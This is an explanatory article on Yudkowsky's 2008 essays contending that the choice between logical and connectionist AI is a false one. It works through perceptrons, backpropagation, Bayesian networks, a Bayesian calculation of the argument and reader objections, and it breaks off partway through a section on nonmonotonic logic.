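# Yudkowsky's 2008 case against choosing between logical and connectionist AI

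## Logical AI, neural networks and Bayesian networks before 2008

In 2008 the American artificial intelligence (AI) theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued, in essays on the blog Overcoming Bias, that the choice between logic and neural networks as the basis for AI is a false one. He held that each is one algorithm in a very large space of possible algorithms, and that the failure of one is no evidence for the other. He also argued that probability theory explains why any accurate mind works. In *Searching for Bayes-Structure* he wrote that a mind which arrives at true beliefs must be doing something "at least vaguely Bayesian".

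### Logical AI and expert systems

Logical AI, also known as symbolic AI or GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), covers programs that store statements as symbols and derive new statements by formal rules. Many of these programs used first-order logic, a formal language with names for individual things, predicates for their properties and relations, and variables that let a programmer write "all" and "some". A very small database in this style might hold two statements:

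- human(Socrates)
- for all x, human(x) → mortal(x)

To derive a new statement, the program substitutes "Socrates" for x in the general rule, which yields human(Socrates) → mortal(Socrates). Because human(Socrates) is already in the database, the program may add mortal(Socrates). Neither step depends on what the words mean. If a programmer replaced "human" with "raven" and "mortal" with "black" throughout, the program would take the same steps and derive black(Socrates). The method guarantees that if the starting statements are true, everything the program derives from them is also true.

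The commercial form of symbolic AI was the expert system, a program that imitates a specialist by applying IF-THEN rules, which programmers usually obtained by interviewing human experts. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to suggest which bacteria were causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. When the current situation matches a rule's IF part, an expert system carries out the THEN part, and when no rule matches, the programmer writes another. Marvin Minsky explained in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990) that this works well on small problems, but that as the rules accumulate, each new one becomes more likely to interact with the others in ways nobody intended.

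### The perceptron, XOR and backpropagation

Connectionism is an approach to AI that uses networks of simple units whose connection strengths are learned. Dennett (1989), in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, traces the name to a 1982 paper by Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, but the idea is older.

The best-known early neural network is the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, the total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. To train it, a researcher gives it an example whose correct output is t. If the perceptron outputs y, each weight wᵢ changes by η(t − y)xᵢ and b changes by η(t − y), where η is a small step size. If the output is correct, t − y is zero and nothing changes. If it outputs 0 when the correct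 output is 1, the weights on the active inputs go up, so the total for that example will be higher next time. If some setting of the weights gives the correct output for every example, repeating this procedure over the examples will find one.

No such setting exists for some simple tasks. The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"), where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

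| x₁ | x₂ | Required output | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding w₁ + b > 0 to w₂ + b > 0 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, removing one b cannot lower the sum, so w₁ + w₂ + b must also be above zero, but the last row of the table requires it to be zero or negative. In geometric terms, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and a perceptron can only divide them with a straight line. No straight line puts one pair of opposite corners on one side and the other pair on the other. Minsky and Seymour Papert published this result in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and by Yudkowsky's account it stopped neural-network research for ten years.

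A hidden layer, an extra layer of units between input and output, removes the limit. One hidden unit can output 1 when at least one input is 1 (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0), and another can output 1 only when both are (x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0). The output unit then computes XOR by subtracting the second unit's output from the first's and outputting 1 when the result exceeds 0.5. The hidden units must be nonlinear, as their thresholds make them here. If each unit only passed on a weighted sum, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the network could again only separate inputs with a straight line.

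Setting such weights by hand is easy for XOR and hopeless for recognising faces, so the practical problem was to learn them. The perceptron's rule gives no help here, because nobody knows the "right answer" for a hidden unit. A hard threshold makes things worse: a tiny change in a weight usually changes nothing at all in the output. Backpropagation works with smooth units instead, whose output rises gradually from 0 to 1. The network processes an example, and the program measures the error E at the output. It then applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers. For a weight w that feeds a hidden unit h, which in turn feeds the output y, the calculation is

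∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂y × ∂y/∂h × ∂h/∂w.

The result is the rate at which the error would change if w changed slightly. The program computes this for every weight and moves each one a small step in the direction that reduces the error, a procedure known as gradient descent. Nothing guarantees that it ends at the best possible weights, but in practice it often ends at good ones. Paul Werbos described the method in his doctoral thesis of 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. (Yudkowsky remarked that it had taken seventeen years to get there from the perceptron. One commenter put it at five, then conceded the point, having counted from the 1969 book.)

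### Bayes' rule and Bayesian networks

Probability theory treats belief as a matter of degree and lays down how evidence should change it. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. Someone who sees clouds through the window and becomes more confident of rain is roughly applying Bayes' theorem. This example comes from Kinney's *Causal Structures for Evidential Reasoning*, a short introduction to a 1986 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

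Applying Bayes' rule to many beliefs at once is difficult because a complete table of probabilities for n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ entries. Pearl developed Bayesian networks through the 1980s to address this problem. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables connected by arrows, which usually run from cause to effect. Following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the matching entries from these tables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. When each variable has few parents, as with a burglar alarm that either a burglar or an earthquake can set off, these small tables can replace the complete table.

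### Minsky's objection to the two camps

By the end of the 1980s, symbolic and connectionist researchers were openly hostile to each other. Dennett wrote in 1989 of "ideological foes" who hoped to dispose of connectionism all at once. Minsky wrote that asking which approach is best "is simply a wrong question", even though he had co-written the book that did most to discredit perceptrons.

The title of Minsky's paper lists three oppositions. Logical reasoning applies a rule only when its conditions match exactly, while analogical reasoning can rely on similarity. Symbolic systems store knowledge as expressions, while connectionist ones store it as numerical weights. "Neat" researchers want a uniform theory whose properties they can prove, while "scruffy" ones combine whatever mechanisms work. These oppositions do not fully coincide. An expert system with hundreds of ad hoc rules is symbolic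 but fairly scruffy. A multilayer network, as Minsky pointed out, is homogeneous and mathematically simple, which is a large part of its appeal to neat researchers.

Yudkowsky found serious faults in both logical AI and neural networks. Logic allows no near misses or exceptions, and outside mathematics a statement that begins "for all x" is nearly always shorthand for something less certain. Networks were good at recognising patterns but poor at parsing a sentence or picking out the separate objects in a crowded scene. He worried most about their opacity, because nothing outside a network could access the knowledge held in its weights. He expected uniform networks to start failing as problems grew, though he allowed that this might happen only with problems larger than anyone needed to solve. Later results from very large networks count against that expectation.

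Minsky concluded that the antagonism was a passing matter of scientific politics and "not a valid technical issue", and he wanted systems that combined symbolic and connectionist parts. He had thus rejected the choice eighteen years before Yudkowsky did, and with far more standing in the field. They disagreed about what should replace it. Yudkowsky thought probability was the unifying theory. Minsky blamed much of AI's trouble on the search for "unified theories" and thought researchers should look to biology, where evolution has accumulated thousands of specialised mechanisms, rather than to physics.

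### The field in 2008

By the time Yudkowsky wrote, much of the field had moved away from both logical and connectionist AI. A history column in Communications of the ACM describes the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s as owing nothing to statistics or probability. Interest in AI peaked in the 1980s because of enthusiasm for expert systems, and research then shifted towards probabilistic methods. According to the column, neural networks did not initially drive that shift, and their revival was largely called machine learning rather than AI.

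Probabilistic methods had some visible successes. In 2005 a Stanford team under Sebastian Thrun won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a 212-kilometre desert race for driverless cars, on a course the teams saw only two hours before the start. In *Selling Nonapples* Yudkowsky recalled Thrun crediting the win to a shared way of representing uncertainty across many sensors. Speech recognition and machine translation also relied on statistical models fitted to large datasets. The approach had spread to the study of the human mind as well, where *Technical Introduction* (Griffiths and Yuille, 2008) gave a primer on probabilistic inference.

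Neural networks were a minority interest. Banks had used them since the 1990s to read handwritten cheques, but many machine-learning researchers preferred methods with better-understood mathematics, such as support vector machines, for which training has a single best solution. A standing joke was that having "neural networks" in its title lowered a paper's chances at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that had originally centred on neural networks.

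Hinton and a few others had kept working on neural networks. In 2006 he and two colleagues showed how to train a network of many layers by training one layer at a time, which helped with a problem that had long held deep networks back. The result, which they named a "deep belief network", was a probabilistic model related to both Pearl's networks and the perceptron. Specialists took notice, but the image-recognition result that won over most of the field did not come until 2012. A well-informed reader in 2008 therefore had some reason to follow neural networks, but no strong reason to expect them to succeed.

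The idea that AI was divided into two camps persisted more among the public than among researchers, many of whom in 2008 built neither neural networks nor expert systems. According to LessWrong's summary, Yudkowsky complained that when people outside AI learned what he did, they would ask which of the two he built.

### Yudkowsky and the essays

Yudkowsky was 28 for most of 2008. EA Forum's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives his birth date as 11 September 1979 and describes him as a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2008 the institute was still called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He was already a research fellow there when he wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). His main concern was what he called Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for humans.

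Yudkowsky (1998) rejected both logical and connectionist AI in *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, a mailing-list message he sent at nineteen, writing that "both paradigms are flat wrong." He thought then that people would have to program thought by hand, with a great deal of work. He mentioned probability only in passing.

Overcoming Bias was a group blog about errors in human judgement, and its other main author was the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky posted there at a rate of about one essay a day. These are therefore quick, informal pieces for a general audience, full of jokes and parables, and he did not put them through academic review. The ones that bear on logic, neural networks and probability are:

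- *The "Outside the Box" Box* (12 October 2007), on neural networks as the stock answer to a request for an original idea in AI.
- *The Parable of Hemlock* (3 February 2008), on why no definition of "human" can settle whether hemlock will kill Socrates.
- *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (27 February 2008), on the physical cost of acquiring knowledge.
- *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (28 February 2008), on the probabilistic structure that every accurate mind must have.
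- *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (22 June 2008), on how little a network's resemblance to a brain proves.
- *Selling Nonapples* (13 November 2008), on the emptiness of a plan that consists of avoiding something.
- *The Nature of Logic* (15 November 2008), on what logic is suited to and what it leaves out.
- *Logical or Connectionist AI?* (17 November 2008), on the false choice itself.
- *Failure By Analogy* (18 November 2008), on why things that share one property need not share another.
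- *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (7 December 2008), on the hope of building AI without understanding how intelligence works.

The November dates come from GreaterWrong (2008), a mirror of LessWrong, the site where the posts moved in 2009. The other dates come from its archive pages for October 2007, February 2008 and December 2008, except for the June essay's date, which comes from MinibearRex (2012), who reran the posts for discussion on LessWrong. The December essay is also part of Yudkowsky's long debate with Hanson about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive, and the two reprinted the essay in their book of the debate. Most of the case against the two camps is in *Selling Nonapples*, *The Nature of Logic* and *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, which LessWrong groups as a single sequence.

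## The argument that the two camps are a false choice

Yudkowsky made this case in two essays published four days apart. In *Selling Nonapples* he argued that rejecting one approach to AI does almost none of the work of designing another. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* he used this argument against people who recommended neural networks on the grounds that logical AI had failed. LessWrong's *Lawful intelligence* page, which lists his posts on the subject, gives "Wrong!" as the correct answer to the second essay's title.

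### Why rejecting an approach does not choose another

The first essay takes its title from a parable. Some workers are building a wagon out of wood, and it keeps catching fire. One of them says they should build it from nonwood, and should also take nonapples to market, since people buy far more nonapples than apples. A worker told to use wood still has to choose between oak and pine, but knows roughly what to buy. "Nonwood" could mean iron, glass or water, so the instruction is nearly useless.

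Yudkowsky thought some fashionable words in AI had the same defect. "Asynchronous" means only that a program's parts do not run in step. Running in step is one way to keep the parts from interfering with each other, so a programmer who gives it up has to find another. "Parallel" covers any number of processors, including the special case of one, which is serial processing.

He connected this to inductive bias, the assumptions a learner brings to its data. For example, suppose a researcher trains a perceptron to output 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are the first three rows of the XOR table, and any weights that fit them also make the perceptron output 1 for (1, 1), which was not in its training data. If the task is OR, where the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, the perceptron has learned all of it from three examples, but if the task is XOR, it gets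 the fourth case wrong. A learner with no assumptions would avoid that mistake, but only because it could not predict the fourth case at all without being trained on it.

More generally, the "no-free-lunch" theorems show that an assumption that speeds up learning in one environment must slow it down in some other. Yudkowsky wrote that learning is possible at all because the real universe is a highly ordered special case. A good architecture therefore makes strong assumptions that fit the world, which saves its users work. If an architecture is defined mainly by what it leaves out, its users have to supply the missing order themselves. Programmers call the extreme case a "Turing tarpit", where everything is possible but nothing is easy. Someone who writes in machine code can make the chip do anything it is capable of, but Yudkowsky guessed that the work would take about a thousand times as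 long.

Robin Hanson commented that economists constantly meet people who say standard economics has failed and propose "non-equilibrium" or "non-selfish" models instead. A later reader thought this unfair to behavioural economists, who do name their alternatives. For example, they use hyperbolic discounting rather than "nonexponential" discounting. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward's value after a delay t is proportional to 1/(1 + kt), a specific curve that an experiment can test.

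### Brooks's reflexes and Thrun's probabilities

Yudkowsky's main example of an approach that removes structure was the work of the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks's "subsumption architecture" builds a robot from many small modules that react directly to their inputs and exchange messages without running in step. It has no central world model or planner. In the standard example, when an insect-like robot's leg hits an obstacle, the robot lifts the leg higher without representing the obstacle or planning a way round it. Brooks held that intelligence emerges from the interaction between such a robot and its surroundings.

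As Yudkowsky understood it, commercial systems made little use of the architecture because it was nearly impossible to program. A programmer can foresee what a handful of modules will do together. As more are added, it gets harder to be sure that lifting one leg while sending messages to other modules will still produce sensible walking.

Yudkowsky contrasted Brooks with Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team had won the 2005 desert race with a car called Stanley. In *Probabilistic Algorithms in Robotics*, Thrun (2000) conjectured that a robot does better if it keeps track of its own uncertainty and acts accordingly. He applied this to localisation, working out where a robot is on a map it already has, which is hard because sensors are noisy and different places can look alike.

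Suppose a robot is beside one of three identical doors in a corridor. The second door is two metres beyond the first, and the third is five metres beyond the second. The robot's sensor reports a door 90% of the time when it faces one and 10% of the time when it faces a blank wall. Each door starts with a probability of 1/3. The robot rolls forward two metres and the sensor reports a door. If the robot started at the first door, it is now at the second, and the probability of that report was 0.9. If it started at the second or third, it is facing a wall, and the probability was 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it started at the first door is now

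0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82.

A robot in a hallway of identical doors cannot tell them apart from its current sensor reading alone. It has to combine the reading with a record of how far it has moved. Yudkowsky mentioned hallways as one of the simple settings where a robot needs to reason about its own history.

Thrun had also written CES, an extension of the programming language C++. It let programmers treat probability distributions as an ordinary data type and leave gaps in a program for the computer to fill in from training examples. He used it to write a 137-line program for a small robot that delivered mail along corridors, and trained the robot in under two hours. He said that comparable systems usually needed at least a hundred times as much code. CES also cut a localisation program from 5,000 lines to 52. Yudkowsky explained that probability distributions and gradient descent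 had narrowed the space of possible programs, leaving the programmer much less to do. Since neural networks also learn by gradient descent, this comparison is evidence against Brooks's approach but not against neural networks.

Stanley's win was the more famous success. Yudkowsky thought the race was a fair test even by the standards of "scruffy" researchers, because the sensors were imperfect, the computers had to fit in the car, and the prize went to the fastest team to finish. He recalled Thrun's explanation from memory and thought it probably meant "we used Bayesian methods", if particle filtering counts as Bayesian. In particle filtering, a program keeps many guesses about the robot's position and favours those that best match the sensor readings. The race does not show that CES was a good tool for large projects. One commenter pointed out that the team's paper on the car did not mention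 CES.

Yudkowsky concluded that many supposed AI architectures "aren't choices. They're just protests." This goes too far as a description of Brooks's work, as several readers told him. One of them, Venu, argued that if people had built robots with Brooks's subsumption architecture, it must be a real one. Yudkowsky replied that almost any AI idea can be made to work on a few examples, and that the deadly words are "now we just have to scale it up". Another reader pointed out that Brooks had copied living animals, which is much more specific than "anything without a plan". The architecture also specified what the modules were and how one could override another. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the comments that Brooks had written real programs and made money from them. Brooks founded iRobot, and Yudkowsky believed that its Roomba vacuum cleaner used the subsumption architecture.

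Yudkowsky was also less sure of the facts than the essay suggests. A roboticist whose team had won the robot football world cup had told a commenter called Shane that people liked subsumption because it worked really well and was the simplest way to program many things, and that all the top teams used it at the time. This did not match what Yudkowsky had heard, and he said he would treat his own information as unstable until he knew more. He suggested that subsumption might suit a Roomba but not a driverless car. That is reasonable, but it makes the choice depend on the task, whereas the essay had presented subsumption as a general mistake.

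### The Lemon Glazing Fallacy

*Logical or Connectionist AI?* describes how people promoted neural networks as a revolt against logic, associating networks with freedom and flexibility, and logic with control and rigidity. The promoters left out the mathematics of backpropagation, which Yudkowsky thought was much deeper than that of the syllogism about Socrates. He compared the difference to that between Newton and Aristotle. The promoters argued that logical systems had failed to produce real AI, so intelligence is not logical, and AI therefore needs "bottom-up" methods such as neural networks.

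Yudkowsky called this the Lemon Glazing Fallacy, after a parody of it:

- All past attempts at AI have failed to produce real intelligence.
- None of those attempts included delicious lemon glazing.
- Therefore, AI with lemon glazing will succeed.

The premises are true, but they would be equally true of any other untried ingredient. The argument for neural networks sounds better only because the listener already believes that there are two options. If a researcher said that technique 283 had failed and that everyone should therefore adopt technique 420, someone would ask about technique 59,832. A listener who believed that 283 and 420 were the only possibilities would instead see every failure of one as support for the other.

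Yudkowsky added that a system's failure does not show which part was at fault. A computer stops working if someone removes its power cord, but that does not mean the ideal computer would have no processor or fans. Every failed AI program had also run on silicon, and nobody took this as a reason to make transistors out of carbon. He believed that logical AI would never produce general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon, but he said this followed from his own view of intelligence and that the record of failures was not even suggestive evidence for it.

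### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much the failure of one approach should raise the probability that another is right. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a probability of 0.4 that logic is the right route to AI, 0.1 that neural networks are, and 0.5 that it is something else, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Suppose also that logical AI's failures so far were one-fifth as likely if logic is the right route as if it is not.

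The update multiplies logic's 0.4 by one fifth, giving 0.08, and leaves the other two at 0.1 and 0.5. The three numbers now total 0.68, and dividing each by 0.68 makes them add up to one again. The table compares this with the case where logic and neural networks are the only options, starting from the same four-to-one ratio.

| Right route to AI | Three options: before | Three options: after | Two options: before | Two options: after |
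|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.400 | 0.118 | 0.800 | 0.444 |
| Neural networks | 0.100 | 0.147 | 0.200 | 0.556 |
| Something else | 0.500 | 0.735 | – | – |

If logical AI and neural networks are the only two options, the failure of logical AI makes neural networks the favourite. When "something else" is included as a third option, the same failure raises the probability of neural networks only from 0.10 to about 0.15, because most of the probability that logical AI loses goes to "something else". Even if logical AI had been ruled out completely, the probability of neural networks would be only 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Yudkowsky is therefore right to object to the inference, provided that a good deal of probability belongs outside the two camps.

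The calculation so far also leaves out the record of neural networks, which by Yudkowsky's count had gone 30 years without producing real AI. If that record was also five times less likely assuming networks are the right route, the probability that they are falls to about 0.03. In the two-option version, it returns to its starting value of 0.2.

A supporter of neural networks could fairly reply that this is too harsh, because far fewer people had worked on them and the computers of the time may have been too slow to test them properly. If their record was only twice as unlikely, their probability ends at about 0.08, still below the initial 0.10. It ends above 0.10 only if the factor is below about 1.55. But then the case for them depends on how little they had been tested and what they might do with more computing power. Those are reasons about neural networks themselves, which is what Yudkowsky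 was asking for.

Yudkowsky was wrong, though, to deny that the failures were any evidence against logic. In the example, they cut the probability that logic was the right route from 0.4 to 0.12. For the failures to be no evidence, they would have to be equally likely whether or not logic was the right route. That is close to true of silicon, since a bad program will fail on any chip, but it is much harder to believe of logic, because many able people had worked on it for decades.

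### Systems that fit neither camp

The numerical argument works only if there are real alternatives outside the two camps, and Yudkowsky offered several, including Bayesian networks. These share many of the qualities that people admired in neural networks, such as being parallel and distributed and being able to reason from incomplete evidence, but their calculations follow from the axioms of probability. A programmer can write in the probabilities by hand or have the system learn them from data. When an exact answer would take too long to compute, a program can estimate it by random sampling. The estimate approaches the right answer as the samples accumulate, though in practice people often stop before it gets there. Yudkowsky considered this approach simply "a different point in the space of algorithms" and thought it was a mistake to describe it as combining the advantages of logic and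 neural networks.

Another of his examples was a robot he had seen in a presentation at the Redwood Neuroscience Institute's first seminar. It went from walking to running in about a minute of learning, with some outside support to keep it stable. Its "neural network" had about twenty neurons, which the builders had based on detailed study of biology, giving each its own name and equation. They knew how the network worked, unlike the builders of most networks trained by backpropagation. With so few neurons, there was also little point in praising it as "parallel" or "distributed".

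The last of these examples was Google's translation program. Someone at a conference had told Yudkowsky that it was a triumph for the anti-logical side, because nobody on the team spoke Arabic and yet they had built an Arabic translator from a huge collection of text. Yudkowsky said this meant no more than the fact that Deep Blue's programmers were poor chess players. He believed that the translator used well-understood Bayesian methods. In the usual method of this kind, the program looks for the English sentence e that is most probable given the Arabic sentence a. By Bayes' rule,

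P(e | a) is proportional to P(a | e) × P(e).

The program estimates P(a | e) from documents that exist in both languages. It estimates P(e), the probability that someone would write e in English, from English text alone. Nobody on the team needs to know Arabic for either step.

Peter Norvig of Google was at the same conference, so Yudkowsky asked him. Norvig said that the team had started with a real Bayesian calculation and then moved a couple of steps away from it. Yudkowsky remarked that it had probably never been exact, since such programs treat things as independent when they are not. Norvig answered with the punchline of an old joke: they had established what kind of algorithm it was, and "now we're just haggling over the price." (Google later replaced this kind of translator with a neural network.)

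These examples show that the two camps did not cover every approach to AI, but they are weaker evidence that the division reflected no real difference. The translator learned from examples instead of following rules that linguists had written, so in this respect it was much closer to a neural network than to an expert system. The person at the conference had noticed this important difference but chosen a poor label for it.

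Yudkowsky also dismissed hybrids. He pitied the "poor souls" who tried to escape the usual choice and, after much effort, proposed a system with both logical and neural parts. He said a compromise can sound wise without being the best design. That is a fair criticism of anyone who combines the two for the sake of balance, but it doesn't rebut Minsky, who wanted to combine them because he thought they were good at different things. If designs should be judged by what their parts do, hybrids should be too, and Yudkowsky gave no technical argument against them.

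### Objections from readers

One commenter accepted Yudkowsky's history but thought he had missed what "neural networks" meant to many people in the 1980s, which was continuous computation in general, as opposed to the discrete steps of logic. This commenter had read the two volumes on parallel distributed processing that brought networks back into fashion that decade, and had taken them as an example of a different approach, not as the one right way. Logical AI had not been a single design either. By the 1970s its researchers knew that ordinary logic was not enough and were exploring nonmonotonic logics, in which adding a premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. On this view, the two camps are broad classes of approaches, and it is reasonable to distinguish them.

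We can include this in the calculation by splitting the 0.5 for "something else" equally between discrete and continuous methods, and assuming that the failures were five times less likely if a discrete method is right than if a continuous one is. The probability that a discrete method is right then falls from 0.65 to about 0.27, and the probability that a continuous one is right rises from 0.35 to about 0.73, including about 0.21 for neural networks. So someone who thought that logic had failed because it was discrete had good reason to move to continuous methods, but not yet to pick neural networks. Whether discreteness was to blame is a technical question that the failures alone cannot settle.

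The same commenter also described a cultural split in which AI researchers had not learned continuous mathematics and did not want to see it in their papers, which may partly explain why backpropagation took so long to arrive. In another comment, Harris agreed with Yudkowsky that people made the arguments he complained about, but said that researchers had mostly outgrown them. "Neural networks" had for a while been a stand-in for statistical learning, until serious researchers began to study it directly.

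Yvain, a commenter on *Selling Nonapples*, raised a different objection, that "not X" can be valuable advice when X is a trap. If 90 out of 100 researchers are working on a dead end, persuading them to stop could multiply the effort on everything else by ten, even if nobody tells them where to go. Yvain compared this to a traveller stuck in a ditch, for whom climbing the last few metres to the top may take most of the effort of a mile's journey. Yudkowsky called this a fair point, but replied that "be atheist" is advice a person can act on, unlike "sell nonapples". Another reader warned that "not X" may itself become a trap if people treat it as an answer and stop looking. Yvain's point holds for a field that one approach dominates, but it had less force in 2008, when most researchers had already left logical AI.

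Yudkowsky and his commenters also argued about the seventeen years between the perceptron and backpropagation. Yudkowsky thought the idea was so simple in retrospect that he would have guessed a gap of a few hours, or three days at most. He used the delay to attack people who said that work on Friendly AI could wait because AI was 30 years away. Russell, a commenter, thought Yudkowsky was predicting superintelligence within 30 years, and objected that slow progress in the past hardly supported that. Another reader explained Yudkowsky's point, that the theory needed for Friendly AI might itself take more than 30 years, and Russell accepted this. A third commenter thought a similar problem would take much less time now, with more researchers, better communication and faster computers. The delay shows that simple mathematics can take a long time to find, but a single case gives little idea of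 how long the next piece will take.

The most technical criticism was signed "Marvin Minsky", though the signature does not prove he wrote it. The commenter said that Yudkowsky had repeated misinformation about *Perceptrons* from people who had not read it, and that the book's real lesson concerned patterns such as connectedness (whether a picture contains one object or several). The commenter believed that even a multilayer network could not recognise connectedness unless it had about as many layers as the picture has points, but admitted to having no decent proof. The commenter also accused connectionists of keeping quiet about such failures, perhaps for fear of losing investors, and contrasted them with physicists, who may win a Nobel Prize for refuting a popular theory.

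Yudkowsky replied that he had never said backpropagation invalidated the book. He said he was "no fan of neurons" and would not be surprised if nobody had trained a network to recognise connectedness, because it is a property of the whole picture and most networks detected local features. He did not challenge the claim about layers, which is too pessimistic. A network can first work out which points are joined by a path of one step, then two, then four, and so on. Each doubling takes two layers of threshold units. The first checks whether two shorter paths meet at a given midpoint, and the second checks whether any midpoint works. Twenty doublings, or about 40 layers, are enough for a picture with a million points. However, the network would need an impractically large number of units, and gradient descent might not find the right weights.

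## What logic can do, and how a Bayesian network handles the burglar alarm

Yudkowsky gave most of his reasons for ruling out logical AI in *The Nature of Logic*. He was writing against people who thought the failure of logical databases was a failure of reason, and who concluded that AI needed emotions. He thought logic was very good at one kind of job, but that AI researchers had used it for a different kind.

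### What a valid argument leaves out

The essay builds on *The Parable of Hemlock*, in which a philosophy student watches Socrates drink poison. The student is certain that Socrates will die, because all men are mortal by definition and Socrates is a man. When Socrates survives, the student concludes with the same certainty that Socrates is not a man.

The student's argument is valid, but if being mortal is part of the definition of "man", nobody can know that Socrates is a man until he has died. The argument would also be valid in a world where hemlock was harmless, so its validity is no evidence about what the hemlock will do. An onlooker might instead recall that the last thirty people who drank hemlock soon fell over, and guess that Socrates, who resembles them in other ways, will too. The guess could be wrong, but it is based on facts about hemlock.

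Logic can still help the onlooker work out what such guesses imply. Yudkowsky compared this to asking whether 29,384,209 is prime. The rules of arithmetic already determine the answer, but someone who knows the rules still has to calculate it.

In *The Nature of Logic*, Yudkowsky argued that a logical database does only a small part of the thinking. Someone has to pick Socrates out from the background, notice that he resembles other things that talk and wear clothes, and decide that "human" is a useful category for them. That person then types human(Socrates), and the program returns mortal(Socrates). The person takes this to mean that the man holding the cup is in danger, decides that his death would be bad, and knocks the cup away. The program had no reason for choosing its one step, because the rules of logic determine which inferences are allowed but not which to make first. Yudkowsky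 therefore thought logic was better suited to checking proofs than to finding them. Readers can test this claim against later work on theorem provers.

One reader objected that people may be born with the ability to recognise other people. If so, evolution would have formed much of the category, but the database would still have formed none of it.

### Why logic suits computer chips

Yudkowsky's example of a good job for logic was checking a computer chip's design. A company that sells a chip with a hundred million transistors does not want to recall it over a multiplication error, but it cannot test every case. There are 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years. Instead, an engineer can write statements about the transistors, such as "whenever X is 0 at one moment, Y is 1 at the next", and prove from them that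 the chip multiplies correctly.

The method depends on the relation between statements and models, where a model is a particular collection of things that the statements might describe. From "all green objects are round" and "all round objects are soft", a program can derive "all green objects are soft" without examining any objects, because the third statement is true in every model where the first two are true. If each step in a proof preserves truth in this way, so do a million steps, and a single proof covers all 2¹²⁸ cases.

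The proof applies to a real chip only if the chip matches the statements. Transistors usually do, because they are distinct objects with two clear states and rarely fail. Everyday things match less well. A detector might label a borderline object green one time and not green the next, and then no model with a fixed set of green objects describes its output.

Small error rates also accumulate. If each step in an argument holds 999 times in 1,000, and the failures are independent, the probability that all n steps hold is 0.999ⁿ. That is 99% for ten steps and 37% for a thousand. For a million steps it is below 10⁻⁴³⁴, which is zero for every practical purpose. (The conclusion might still be true by luck, but the argument would give no reason to believe it.)

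A theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) makes this more precise and does not require the failures to be independent. If a statement's uncertainty is defined as one minus its probability, then the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Ten premises, each 99.9% certain, therefore guarantee a conclusion that is at least 99% certain, but with a million such premises the theorem gives no guarantee about the conclusion.

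The theorem also shows that Yudkowsky was slightly wrong to count steps. Uncertainty comes from the premises, so if three premises are each 99.9% probable, a conclusion that follows from them is at least 99.7% probable, even if the proof runs to a million lines. His example still works because a rule that fails once in a thousand uses is a new uncertain premise each time someone applies it to another transistor or person.

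### Detachment, and the attempt to do without it

In first-order logic, once a program has derived a statement, it can use that statement without keeping a record of the derivation. This property is called detachment, and mathematicians rely on it whenever they cite a theorem without repeating the proof. A related property, monotony, means that adding premises never removes a conclusion.

Both properties cause trouble when the rules have exceptions. Suppose a homeowner's database contains two plausible rules:

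- earthquake → alarm
- alarm → burglar

If the owner enters "earthquake", the program derives "alarm" and then "burglar", so it has "proved" from an earthquake that there is a burglar. The database stores "alarm" as the same statement whether someone heard the alarm or predicted it from an earthquake. The second rule therefore applies in both cases, although only a heard alarm is evidence of a burglar.

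In Yudkowsky's version of the problem, the owner hears the alarm and concludes that there is a burglar, then learns of an earthquake and wants to withdraw the conclusion. But if the police had reported the burglar, the earthquake would be no reason to withdraw it. Whether to withdraw the conclusion depends on where it came from, and after detachment the program no longer has that information.

From the late 1970s, researchers tried to solve such problems with nonmonotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the example of a travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in a database and tells the client that there is none. The agent has not proved this but assumes that the database is complete. John McCarthy's "circumscription" generalised this assumption by having a program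 assume as few exceptions, such as birds that cannot fly, as the known facts allow. Raymond Reiter's "default logic" added rules of the form "if a is known and nothing contradicts b, conclude c". Both date from 1980, when the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted an issue to the subject.

A related method, negation as failure, handles Yudkowsky's example in two rules:

- burglar, if alarm and not earthquake
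- burglar, if police report

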